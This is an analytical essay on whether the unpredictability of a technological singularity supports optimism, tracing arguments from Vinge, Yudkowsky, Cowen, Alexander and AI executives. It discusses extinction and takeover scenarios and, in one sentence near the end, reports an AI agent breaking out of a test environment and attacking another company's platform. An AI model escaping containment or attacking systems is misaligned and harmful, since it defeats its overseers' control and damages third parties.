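# Does an unpredictable singularity imply a good outcome?

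## What is a technological singularity, and what is said to be unpredictable about it?

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier models of it stop working. Most writers on the subject expect that intelligence to be, or soon become, a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist critical of this literature, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which refers to intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" and which Bostrom concedes is vague.

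Some people believe both that nobody can forecast what follows the singularity and that what follows will be very good. Whether the first belief supports the second depends a good deal on what exactly nobody can forecast, and the people who shaped the vocabulary did not all mean the same thing.

### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

In May 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be carrying humanity towards an "essential singularity" after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In Ulam's account, von Neumann did not say whether anyone could foresee what would replace that life, and he did not mention machines cleverer than people.

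In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its human makers could, that machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ..." People who quote Good often leave out this condition. For example, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the passage but stops just before the condition.

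Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, combined the two ideas and added the claim about prediction. He told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the word "singularity" in this sense on a conference panel in 1982. He first used it in print in a magazine column in January 1983. The text that people still cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. It describes four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: in a computer, in a large network of computers and their users, in a person closely coupled to a machine, or through biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected one of these to succeed within thirty years, based mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

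That period has not yet ended. In late 2026, AI systems settle mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. No system yet surpasses the best people in nearly every field, and forecasters disagree about whether one will by 2030.

### Why Vinge thought prediction would fail

Vinge starts from the speed at which different creatures solve problems. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection has to test each variation in the world itself. Humans can imagine what would happen if the river flooded or the bridge were thinner and discard the bad options, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past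 as humans are from the lower animals. Progress would then include making still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter timescale.

Vinge's argument for unpredictability requires a mind that differs from ours in quality, not just speed, which he called "strong superhumanity." A human mind running a million times faster would be alarming, but it would still have the kinds of thoughts that people have. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought that most speculation stopped there. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of doggy living would produce any human insight.

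People predict one another largely by imagining what they would do in a rival's or a customer's place. This gives usable answers because the other mind resembles their own. If strongly superhuman minds decide what happens next, the method fails because those minds are too unlike ours. In a 2008 conversation that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing by holding an interview. Humans would be in roughly the same position with superhuman minds.

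Vinge first met the problem as a science fiction writer. Writers of hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, extrapolate from technology and tell stories about the result. In the essay, he reports that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place what they could not imagine millions of years away. By the early 1990s, if superhuman intelligence was a few decades away, even a story about an empire spanning the solar system had to be set in a world its author could not describe. When asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity, Vinge said he could offer only analogies, and he compared it to the rise of humankind.

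### What the word borrows from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function loses some regularity it has elsewhere. In the best-known cases, its value also grows without limit, and discussions of technological growth have borrowed that picture. Sandberg gives the standard form, in which the stock of knowledge $X$ grows at the rate $X' = gX^{\varphi}$, where $g$ is a constant and $\varphi$ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up further discovery. If $\varphi = 1$, growth is exponential, so $X$ eventually becomes very large but is finite at every date. If $\varphi$ is greater than 1, $X$ reaches infinity at a definite date.

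For example, if $\varphi = 2$, $g = 0.02$ with time in years, and the starting stock is 1, the solution is $X = 1/(1 - 0.02t)$. Knowledge doubles by year 25 and reaches 5 in year 40 and 50 in year 49. In year 50 the formula is undefined. An exponential curve with the same initial growth rate would have reached about 2.7 by then.

Hardly anyone expects knowledge to become infinite in year 50. Sandberg cites work by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who read the point where a formula reaches infinity as an idealisation that foreshadows an abrupt change of regime, in which something left out of the formula takes over before the formula breaks down. Sandberg also complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into thinking that believers in a technological singularity must believe in a literal infinity, which lets critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

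Replying to commentators in 1998, Vinge explained the term as a metaphor from general relativity, and ultimately from mathematics, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. In slides for a talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) similarly described it as a place "where the rules profoundly change", but not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

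The physical metaphor in fact has two parts, which are easy to confuse. At the centre of a black hole, the equations of general relativity give infinite values and stop being usable. Around the centre lies the event horizon, a surface from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. A breakdown of the equations calls for a better theory, and somebody may find one. A horizon cuts off observation however good the theory is. When Vinge speaks of a more complicated description he is using the breakdown, and when he speaks of an opaque wall he is using something much closer to the horizon. (Physicists can calculate a fair amount about what happens just inside a black hole's horizon, so even the second comparison promises less darkness than people usually take from it.)

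### The prediction horizon among other meanings

In 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings of "technological singularity" found in the literature. They include accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and a crisis brought on by growing complexity. A separate meaning, the "prediction horizon", is that rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. Sandberg attributes this meaning to Vinge's essay, but notes that the essay mixes several of the nine.

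Sandberg had made a shorter list of three varieties in the 1990s. In a *transcension*, people or their successors turn into something completely different from present humans. An *inflexion point* is the moment when the S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and starts to level off. The *wall*, or prediction horizon, is the date after which people in the present can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. These can occur separately. For example, a logistic curve, the usual mathematical form of an S-shape, has an inflexion point, but anyone who knows the curve's parameters can predict exactly what follows it. In his 1998 replies, Vinge accepted the wall as part of what he had meant by "singularity".

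Those replies belong to a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson. In his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and 13 did. Bostrom, one of the 13, split the idea into three claims: technological development becomes extremely fast (*verticality*), minds far beyond the human level come into existence (*superintelligence*), and present-day people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards (*unpredictability*). Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but that it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition of a singularity. If superintelligence arrived and technology advanced extremely fast, but someone had forecast the result fairly well, the definition would determine whether this was a singularity that Vinge had been wrong about or not a singularity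 at all.

What "singularity" should mean is, as Bostrom said, a purely verbal question, but the answer matters in practice. A year before he said this, a contributor to a futurist mailing list, citing Vinge, had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that this definition makes the event relative to the observer. It would not occur for him if he found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even while computing power exploded around him. The definition also makes unpredictability true by stipulation rather than by argument. It is clearer to use "singularity" for the upheaval that superhuman intelligence brings about, and to treat unpredictability as a further claim about that upheaval, one that could be false.

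The further claim has a strong and a weak version. *Strong unpredictability* is the claim that nobody can forecast anything about the world after a singularity, including whether it is good or bad. *Weak unpredictability* is the claim that nobody can forecast the details of that world, though people may be able to forecast some of its general features. Weather is unpredictable in this weaker sense. People can forecast that July in Oslo will be warmer than January ten years from now, even though they can't forecast whether it will rain there on a given day.

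Vinge has alternated between saying that the world after the singularity is unknowable and saying only that it is harder to understand. In *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview that Elon University dates to 1995, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Under criticism in the 1998 debate, he retreated to the weaker claim of forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, though he admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger one. Five years later he told Blaschke that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable".

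*Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012), an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out one argument for unpredictability. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, and you are not. The reasoning looks sound, but it only rules out a human predicting every choice the superintelligence makes. A human might still predict a few of those choices, or roughly where they lead. The argument therefore supports only weak unpredictability, though a reader can easily mistake it for support for the strong claim, which is that we cannot predict even whether the future will be good.

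### What Vinge thought might lie beyond the wall

Vinge did not treat the singularity's unpredictability as a reason for optimism. In his 1993 essay, he writes that if the singularity cannot be prevented or confined, the time after it could be "pretty bad". He names the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, but says it may not be the scariest, and draws an analogy with how people treat animals. He expects that a post-human world would still use minds of about human ability as components inside larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication to their task that would have put them in a mental hospital in the 1990s.

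Much of this falls under what philosophers now call an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2009) defines an existential disaster in nearly the same way, but refers to all intelligent life originating on Earth. The second half of the definition matters here because Vinge's human-like components would be alive, and might be numerous, in a future that had gone about as badly as possible.

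Vinge kept to this view. In 1998 he wrote that his version of the singularity "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In another set of slides from 2005, he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon, but added that it could itself be catastrophic and asked what people could do to make the bad versions less likely. He was fairly hopeful about a transition that took years, but found it very difficult to be at all optimistic about one that took less than a hundred hours.

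Vinge's essay also describes a hopeful future in which humans become their own successors, people who choose not to change are treated kindly, and lives last as long as the universe allows. Yet he finds even this future unsettling, because a mind that grows for long enough may have little fellow-feeling left for the person it began as. He sees the prospect both as matching many of humanity's happiest dreams and as closely resembling his own worst case. He declines to choose between these views because he thinks ordinary notions of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds, which the post-human world would no longer contain. Someone who accepts this argument has doubts about the question "will it be good?" and has no basis for answering yes.

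In a short 1996 essay attached to his replies in Hanson's debate, Vinge bases his hope on a guess about what the post-human world would be like, rather than on its unpredictability. He again says that the post-human era is in a sense beyond human knowing, and he grants that people who reason from how humans treat animals have much to fear. But he also compares post-human minds to bacteria and businesses. Bacteria exchange genes so freely that the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions, and when a business fails, much of what its staff knew lives on in other firms. Networked minds with weak boundaries between them might compete in the same way, with little ever lost, and such a world "need not be a cruel" one. Whether or not the comparison holds, strong unpredictability would rule out guesses of this kind.

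## Who has argued from an unpredictable future to a good one?

It is hard to find anyone who explicitly argues that the world after a singularity will be good because nobody can foresee it. Most people who hold both beliefs either state them side by side and leave the listener to infer a connection, or have a separate reason for optimism, such as a view about what very intelligent minds would want or what faster science would do for people. One way to tell these cases apart is to remove the claim that the future is unpredictable and check whether the author has any less reason to expect a good one.

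### Yudkowsky's 1998 essay

In 1998, as a commentator in Hanson's debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity. He admitted that he did not know whether singularities "upgrade mortal races, or disassemble us for spare atoms." He later became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone.

Vinge had based unpredictability on the strangeness of superhuman minds, but Yudkowsky started from the way people imagine the future, keeping all their ordinary assumptions and changing one thing. Those assumptions summarise how the world has worked so far, and he traced them back to evolution, everyday physics and game theory (the mathematics of choices among agents who respond to one another). He thought none of these would survive, because a superintelligence could overrule what evolution had built and turn wasteful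 ordinary matter into computers, and it might have no rivals to play games against. So he would accept an argument about life after the singularity only if its author could program it into an AI that began with no assumptions. His answer to the question of what that life would be like was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

He then asked whether the singularity is a good thing, and answered "Yes." His reasoning goes roughly like this:

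1. Some things really are good, and which things they are is a matter of truth rather than of taste or evolutionary accident.
2. Humans cannot work out what the ultimate good is.
3. Superintelligent beings would be better at working it out, more likely to be moved by it, and better able to bring it about.
4. So creating such beings is the best available step towards the good, whatever the good turns out to be.

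Yudkowsky wrote that he could not model the singularity and could not be sure, but that he was sure enough. He also anticipated objections, and argued that superintelligent beings will think of any rational argument against the singularity that a human can, and will change course or shut themselves down if their own existence is evil. If they exterminate humanity, in his view, they will have reasons so compelling that the victims would agree if they were intelligent enough to follow them.

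Given that reply, no imaginable outcome counts against the conclusion, because any horror a critic describes is either something the superintelligences would avoid or something good in a way that humans can't see. The meaning of "good" has also changed. Most people who ask whether the singularity will be good want to know whether they and their descendants will do well, but on Yudkowsky's premises the singularity could be good even if everyone died.

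The argument depends on its third step, which is a *bridge premise*, an added claim that takes the reasoning from unpredictability to a good outcome. This premise is also a forecast of what the beings in charge of the post-singularity world will try to do, which is the most important feature of that world. Someone who accepted strong unpredictability would have to give it up. Yudkowsky's optimism therefore requires an exception to his claim of unpredictability. His essay belongs with the cases where the optimism is based on something else, here the belief that intelligence finds and follows the good.

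He acknowledged that the argument assumes moral questions have true answers, and that if morality is instead arbitrary and a product of evolution, "I could be suicidally wrong". He accepted the risk because he gave a rational goal precedence over an arbitrary one, even when the rational goal was only hypothetical.

Vinge replied that he felt a strong emotional resonance with the essay, and that this should make him careful. He noted that Yudkowsky had concluded both that the singularity is a "Good Thing" and that an "Inevitable Tide of Time" is bringing it. Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies have also promised something both good and inevitable, and that this combination persuades people whether or not it is true. He added that it is sometimes true, and recommended watching events and comparing them with the scenarios.

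This explains why someone might believe Yudkowsky's conclusion without good grounds, but it doesn't show whether good grounds exist. Vinge applied the same suspicion to himself. In a reply to David Brin, another science fiction writer in the debate, he said he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. Brin had written that he believed a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He meant that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save civilisation. Brin's reason for optimism has nothing to do with unpredictability, and it isn't evidence for the outcome he hoped for.

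### The retraction, and the case that cancelled out

Ten years later, Yudkowsky criticized the argument himself in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He calls his younger self "Eliezer1997" and reconstructs his reasoning from memory, because he found the old writings too painful to reread. The reconstruction includes a step that is only implicit in the 1998 essay, and this step comes closer than anything in that essay to deriving optimism from ignorance.

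Eliezer1997 says he does not know whether life has any meaning. If it has none, he argues, every outcome has a utility of zero. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) The meaningless case then makes no difference when comparing actions, so one can ignore it and act as though life has a meaning. Humans have argued for millennia about what that meaning is without settling it, so he concludes that the problem is probably too hard for them and that they need a superintelligence to solve it.

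In symbols, let $p$ be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let $d$ be the advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one if that is so. The expected advantage of building is

$$p \cdot d + (1-p)\cdot(0-0) = p \cdot d.$$

The second term vanishes, and whether building is a good idea depends only on whether $d$ is positive or negative.

The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky's complaint in 2008 is partly that his younger self misunderstood why it works. The second term would vanish whenever all outcomes had the same utility, even if that utility weren't zero. If every outcome had a utility of 100, for example, the term would be $100-100$. Only differences in utility between outcomes matter to a choice, but Eliezer1997 thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, and used "meaningless" to mean having none of it.

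The serious mistake was to assume that $d$ is positive, which nothing in the calculation shows. Eliezer1997 assumed it because he thought of "should" as a force that would bind any mind that discovered it. He therefore concluded that either a true good exists and binds everyone, including superintelligences, or nothing matters at all. His answer to people who feared extinction was that they were claiming either that wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, or that there is no right thing to do, in which case they had no basis for objecting to anyone's plans.

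Another possibility is that some outcomes are much better than others by the standards people mean when they say "right", and that a superintelligence could understand those standards perfectly well without caring about them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that nothing matters, a 20% chance that a good exists which binds every mind, and a 30% chance that a good exists which superintelligences are free to ignore. If building a superintelligence is worth +100 in the second case and −100 in the third, the expected advantage of building is $0.2 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 100 = -10$. With the last two probabilities swapped, it is +10. The case in which nothing matters contributes zero both times, as Eliezer1997 said, but dropping it doesn't help him determine which of the other two cases he is in.

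Yudkowsky warns readers to be wary when "an admission of ignorance is followed by 'But.'" He had admitted that he did not understand morality, and had then treated the gap in his understanding as something with known properties that he could put into a formula and cancel. He compares this to stepping on a blank spot on a map that may hide a land mine. He also confesses that he was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and would have found this one quickly in an opponent's, but asked of the views he liked only whether he was allowed to believe them.

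The retraction removes one argument that the singularity will go well, but it doesn't prove that the singularity will go badly. It is also a little harsher about Yudkowsky's earlier thinking than the published text warrants, because in 1998 he told his readers that he might be suicidally wrong.

### Cowen's post of March 2023

By 2023 Yudkowsky was predicting disaster. That year the economist Tyler Cowen named him as an example of an extreme pessimist in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. The post is probably the best-known recent text that people read as an argument from unpredictability to optimism. In response, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the reasoning that since we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. Whether Cowen reasons like that depends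 on how the parts of his post fit together.

He opens by claiming that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in an unusual bubble, in which their country dominated much of the world and technology never changed radically. He argues that AI is about to end this technological stability, that American dominance is under strain, and that most people aren't ready for the change. He says it will cause great upheavals and a lot of bad disruption, but he expects the good to "considerably outweigh the bad".

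He makes this forecast before he mentions unpredictability, and supports it with the example of the printing press. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he connects it with the wars of religion and the bloody seventeenth century. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose the press, given the poverty and squalor of the alternative.

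Cowen argues that people can imperfectly forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, but that nobody can forecast its medium-term or long-term effects. He says this applies to Yudkowsky and to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. When people began printing and using fossil fuels, nobody had any real idea of the changes that would follow. People could not foresee the final effects of fire either, and someone could have made a frightening case against using it, yet Cowen judges that going ahead with it was on balance a good thing.

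He concludes from this that when people predict a high risk of extinction from AI, others should not argue with them on their own terms. He thinks the correct response is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility.

He also suggests why intelligent people come to believe in doom. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and it is easier to tell a story of destruction than to describe how a complicated world will hold together. So the longer people reason about the future from a blank slate, he argues, the more pessimistic they become, and they mistake their growing fluency for foresight. Vinge had made a similar point about the opposite belief when he noticed how attractive it is to hear that something is both good and inevitable. Neither point helps estimate how likely either outcome is.

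In the last part of the post, Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had radical uncertainty about its landing safely, and replies that staying on the ground is not an option because the old stasis will end in any case. He thinks people will get something in return for their trouble, because AI makes intelligence more widely available, may help with other existential risks, and could prolong American dominance for a while. He sees no case for waiting while China catches up, doubts that international cooperation is possible, and wonders what sort of civilisation turns away from more intelligence.

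Most of Cowen's case for going ahead with AI does not depend on its effects being unpredictable. The benefits, the rivalry with China and the impossibility of standing still would all be reasons to go ahead even if those effects were fairly easy to foresee. When The Free Press, an online magazine, republished the post, its editor summarised the argument without mentioning prediction: this technology cannot and will not be stopped. Cowen uses unpredictability to set aside the forecasts of doom without refuting them one by one.

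In the passage about fire and printing, Cowen does move from past changes that nobody foresaw to a favourable view of the next one. He never writes that AI will turn out well *because* people can't predict it. But he ends by saying that the point becomes more obvious the longer the historical perspective one takes, and the history he has in mind consists of unforeseen changes that he thinks were worth having. Of the well-known texts, this one comes closest to drawing the inference. The strength of this reasoning depends on whether fire and printing are typical of unforeseen changes, and Cowen offers them as examples without counting how many such changes turned out well.

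He also applies his agnosticism unevenly. He rejects forecasts of extinction because nobody can see that far, yet he keeps his own forecast that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, and his hope that AI will reduce other existential risks. He could reply that he is agnostic about specific scenarios and forecasts only the overall balance. That is reasonable, but it is weak unpredictability, and a pessimist can take the same position and forecast a bad balance.

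Cowen's practical advice is milder than the word "plunge" suggests. He supports constructive work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He presents this work as an ordinary part of improving a technology. Someone who thought that nothing about the result was foreseeable would have trouble explaining why such work was constructive.

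### Recent statements that put the two claims side by side

Since 2024, the leaders of AI companies have often said both that the future is unpredictable and that it will be good, usually in interviews, where nobody expects a worked-out argument. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, did so when he presented its chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk found it somewhat unnerving to have an intelligence far superior to ours, and asked "Will this be bad or good for humanity?" He thought it would most likely be good, but said he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

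In the remarks Hetzner reports, Musk gives no reason for "most likely good", so he is not arguing from the uncertainty to a good outcome. His next remark is about curiosity, and a person can be curious about an outcome they expect to be terrible.

Altman made a similar pair of remarks in the same month, on a podcast with the comedian Theo Von. He said that kids would be fine, though he worried about their parents, and that "No one knows what happens next." *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, a critical commentary on the LessWrong forum, quotes both remarks, then asks why Altman thinks the kids will be fine and whether that is only because they will be used to it.

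Altman did offer a reason elsewhere in the interview. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, quotes him as saying that "all of human history" suggests people will find a way to put themselves at the centre of the story and feel good about it. Like Cowen, Altman appeals to history, but only to predict how people will feel in a world where AI does most of what humans used to do. His prediction assumes they will still be alive. Lichtenberg points out that neither man raised the possibility of AI endangering human life.

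The habit is older than the current AI companies. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who also took part in Hanson's debate, wrote in 1998 that the lessons of history might offer no good guidance after the middle of the 21st century. In the same piece, he looked forward to a world without disease or compulsory death, where nobody would bother to steal what they could make for themselves. But he then asked whether the whole vision was a "cargo-cult delusion".

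### Recent statements that rest on another reason

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that it is "hard to even imagine today what we will have discovered by 2035". Perhaps, he suggests, people will go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonise space the next, or from a breakthrough in materials to a high-bandwidth connection between brains and computers. These examples show that he is unsure which discoveries will come but confident that they will be wonderful. He also forecasts that living through all this will probably feel "impressive but manageable", because the singularity happens bit by bit.

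Altman is optimistic because of scientific progress. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) lists among his essay's highlights the claims that scientific progress is the biggest driver of overall progress, and that AI will speed it up enough to make the future "vastly better than the present". Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* quotes his two conditions, which are to solve the alignment problem and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. If a good future depends on solving the alignment problem first, it does not follow from the future being unknown.

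Altman also believes that most of the path ahead "is now lit", which is nearly the opposite of calling the future unpredictable. He writes in the same essay that humanity is past the event horizon, but that phrase can mean that there is no turning back at least as easily as it can mean that the future is hidden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to convince people that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Mowshowitz disputes Altman's forecast, but neither of them treats the outcome as unknowable.

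Altman has been more cautious about detail when discussing jobs. The Vernon Reporter's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life altering potential* describes an exchange with Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve in which he declined to make specific predictions about work. He said that whole classes of jobs would disappear, new ones would appear, and the result would look "somewhat like most of history". This is weak unpredictability, and all the optimism comes from the comparison with the past.

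Altman's tone has varied since. In July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that superintelligent AI would be "hugely positive" for the world (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's platform. In September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

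Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* did much to popularise the term. Kurzweil's version has an unmistakable break, after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict. Yet he also predicted human-level AI around 2029 and, at the break itself, a merger of humans and computers around 2045, so he was not claiming that everything about the break is unpredictable.

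Musk's forecasts of abundance show how easily "unimaginable" can come to mean "good". In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said that AI and robotics would end scarcity and make saving for retirement pointless. In the interview transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he expects more abundance than people can conceive of, with AI and robots eventually satisfying every human desire. He is predicting a definite direction, and only the amount of abundance is beyond imagining. When the hosts asked why he was optimistic, he said that capturing even a millionth of the sun's output would give humanity more than a thousand times the energy that anyone could produce on Earth. He also predicted social unrest, because so much change would frighten people, and wondered whether people would want a future in which they get everything they ask for.

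Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he gave a different kind of reason, saying that for quality of life it is "better to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" (World Economic Forum, 2026). This is advice about which mistake is more pleasant to live with. It depends on uncertainty, because choosing the more cheerful belief makes sense only while the facts don't rule it out. But the advice would be equally good or bad whether the chance of a good outcome were 90% or 10%, so it cannot be a reason to think that the chance is high.

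Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is even further from arguing from ignorance. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reports his prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything the human mind can) will let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030". That may well be wrong, but it is specific. When Hassabis does stress how little people understand, he doesn't use it to predict a good outcome, but writes with two colleagues on the DeepMind Institute's website that people urgently need to understand AGI's implications better as it approaches.

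Two other writers from inside or near the AI companies say openly that a good outcome depends on what people do. Jack Clark of Anthropic told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026 to expect rapid and significant change. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) writes that he thinks the early stages of the singularity have begun, and that humanity can share in the benefits if it exercises "proper foresight and restraint". The philosopher Stephen Cave calls for a utopianism of humility and hope that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that if AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. Both arguments require the future to be at least partly predictable, because people can't use restraint or choice to bring about a good outcome if they can't tell what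 effect their actions would have.

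## Does a good outcome follow from unpredictability?

Written out in full, the inference is short:

1. Nobody can forecast what the world will be like after a singularity.
2. Therefore, the world after a singularity will be very good.

The first line doesn't mention good or bad, so the second doesn't follow from it without a further claim. Most everyday arguments also rely on something the speaker takes for granted. "It's raining, so let's take the bus" assumes that people dislike getting wet. This inference could work in the same way if some plausible unstated claim connected the two lines. Whether any claim can do that depends on how much the first line rules out.

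### If nobody can forecast anything

Strong unpredictability rules out any forecast of whether the world after a singularity will be good or bad, including the forecast that it will be very good. Asserting both strong unpredictability and a very good outcome is like saying of a coin in a sealed box that nobody can tell how it landed and that it landed heads. Both statements could be true, but nobody can have good grounds for believing both, because good grounds for believing that the coin landed heads would make it false that nobody can tell.

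No added premise can make this version of the argument work. Suppose such a premise, combined with strong unpredictability, showed that the future will be good. Anyone who knew the premise could then forecast a good future, so strong unpredictability would be false. Concluding only that the future will probably be very good doesn't help, because that is also a forecast, just as a 90% chance of rain is.

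### If nobody can forecast the details

Weak unpredictability is compatible with confidence in a good outcome. A casino owner can't forecast where a roulette ball will stop, but can count on making money over a year. On a wheel with 37 pockets, a one-dollar bet on a single number wins once in 37 spins on average and pays 35 dollars, so the player loses an average of about 2.7 cents per spin. If the casino paid 37 dollars instead, the player would gain an average of about 2.7 cents per spin and the owner would eventually go broke. The spins are equally unpredictable in both casinos, so someone who knew only that they were unpredictable could not tell which casino to invest in.

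For the singularity, an optimist needs something that does the job of the payout:

1. Nobody can forecast the details of the world after a singularity.
2. When nobody can forecast the details of such a change, the result is usually very good.
3. Therefore, the world after a singularity will probably be very good.

This argument is reasonable if its second line, a bridge premise, is true, but that premise needs its own evidence. Some bridge premises make the first line unnecessary. For example, if superintelligent beings reliably find and follow the good, as Yudkowsky believed in 1998, the future will be good whether or not anyone can forecast its details.

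Probability theory makes the point more exact. Let $G$ be the claim that the outcome is good, and let $E$ be the fact that nobody can forecast the details. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds of a good outcome before anyone considers $E$, and the left side is the odds afterwards. The middle fraction is the probability that people would find the details unpredictable if a good outcome lay ahead, divided by the probability that they would if a bad one did. If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and $P(G \mid E) = P(G)$. Someone who started at 90% or 10% then stays there, so a high final probability can come only from a high prior, which is the probability they gave $G$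 before considering $E$.

An optimist could deny that the fraction is 1. Perhaps good futures are harder to foresee than bad ones, because a flourishing civilisation can take more forms than a dead planet can. If people were twice as likely to find the details unpredictable before a good future as before a bad one, a 50% prior for a good outcome would rise to about 67%. This position is coherent, but it requires an additional claim, and a pessimist can make the opposite one. A world that still suited humans would have to keep many things familiar to people today, which might make it easier to foresee.

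"Nobody can forecast what the world will be like after a singularity; therefore, it will be very bad" has the same premise and form as the original argument, so the premise supports both conclusions equally well. An optimist who rejects the pessimistic version needs a reason that doesn't count equally against the optimistic one. That reason will itself be a bridge premise, and the optimistic conclusion will depend on it.

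### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander named the fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen's March 2023 post. He argues that "it'll be fine" doesn't follow from "we have literally no idea how it could go".

In Alexander's older example, people reasoned this way for years about human-level AI. Nobody had any idea when it would arrive, so they saw no need to worry about it yet. AI then advanced faster than most people had expected. As Alexander points out, something can happen soon even when nobody has any idea when it will happen.

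Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, so he thought survival about twice as likely. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long criticism of such forecasts, gives the range of Alexander's estimates as one in five to one in three. Alexander added that he would still call the argument bad if AI turned out to be the best thing that ever happened. He is right, because a guess can come true even if the guesser had no reason for it.

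Alexander also considered three stronger arguments that Cowen might have had in mind. One relies on how rarely anything has threatened to kill everyone, and another counts extinction as a single possibility among a hundred. The third is a rule about the burden of proof, on which people should treat a danger as having no chance of happening until somebody proves it. He objects to this rule with an example from the start of the Covid pandemic. In his account, doctors found no studies on whether the new virus could spread between people, and told the public that there was no evidence it could. They had no evidence that it couldn't, either, but they took "it doesn't spread" as the default, and the virus did spread.

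Alexander's last complaint is that Cowen never gives a number for the risk of extinction. Cowen calls it a "distant possibility", which could mean 1%, 5–10% or even 33%. Alexander suspects that the phrase lets Cowen avoid the charge of ruling extinction out while still implying that readers shouldn't worry, though perhaps no single figure would justify both.

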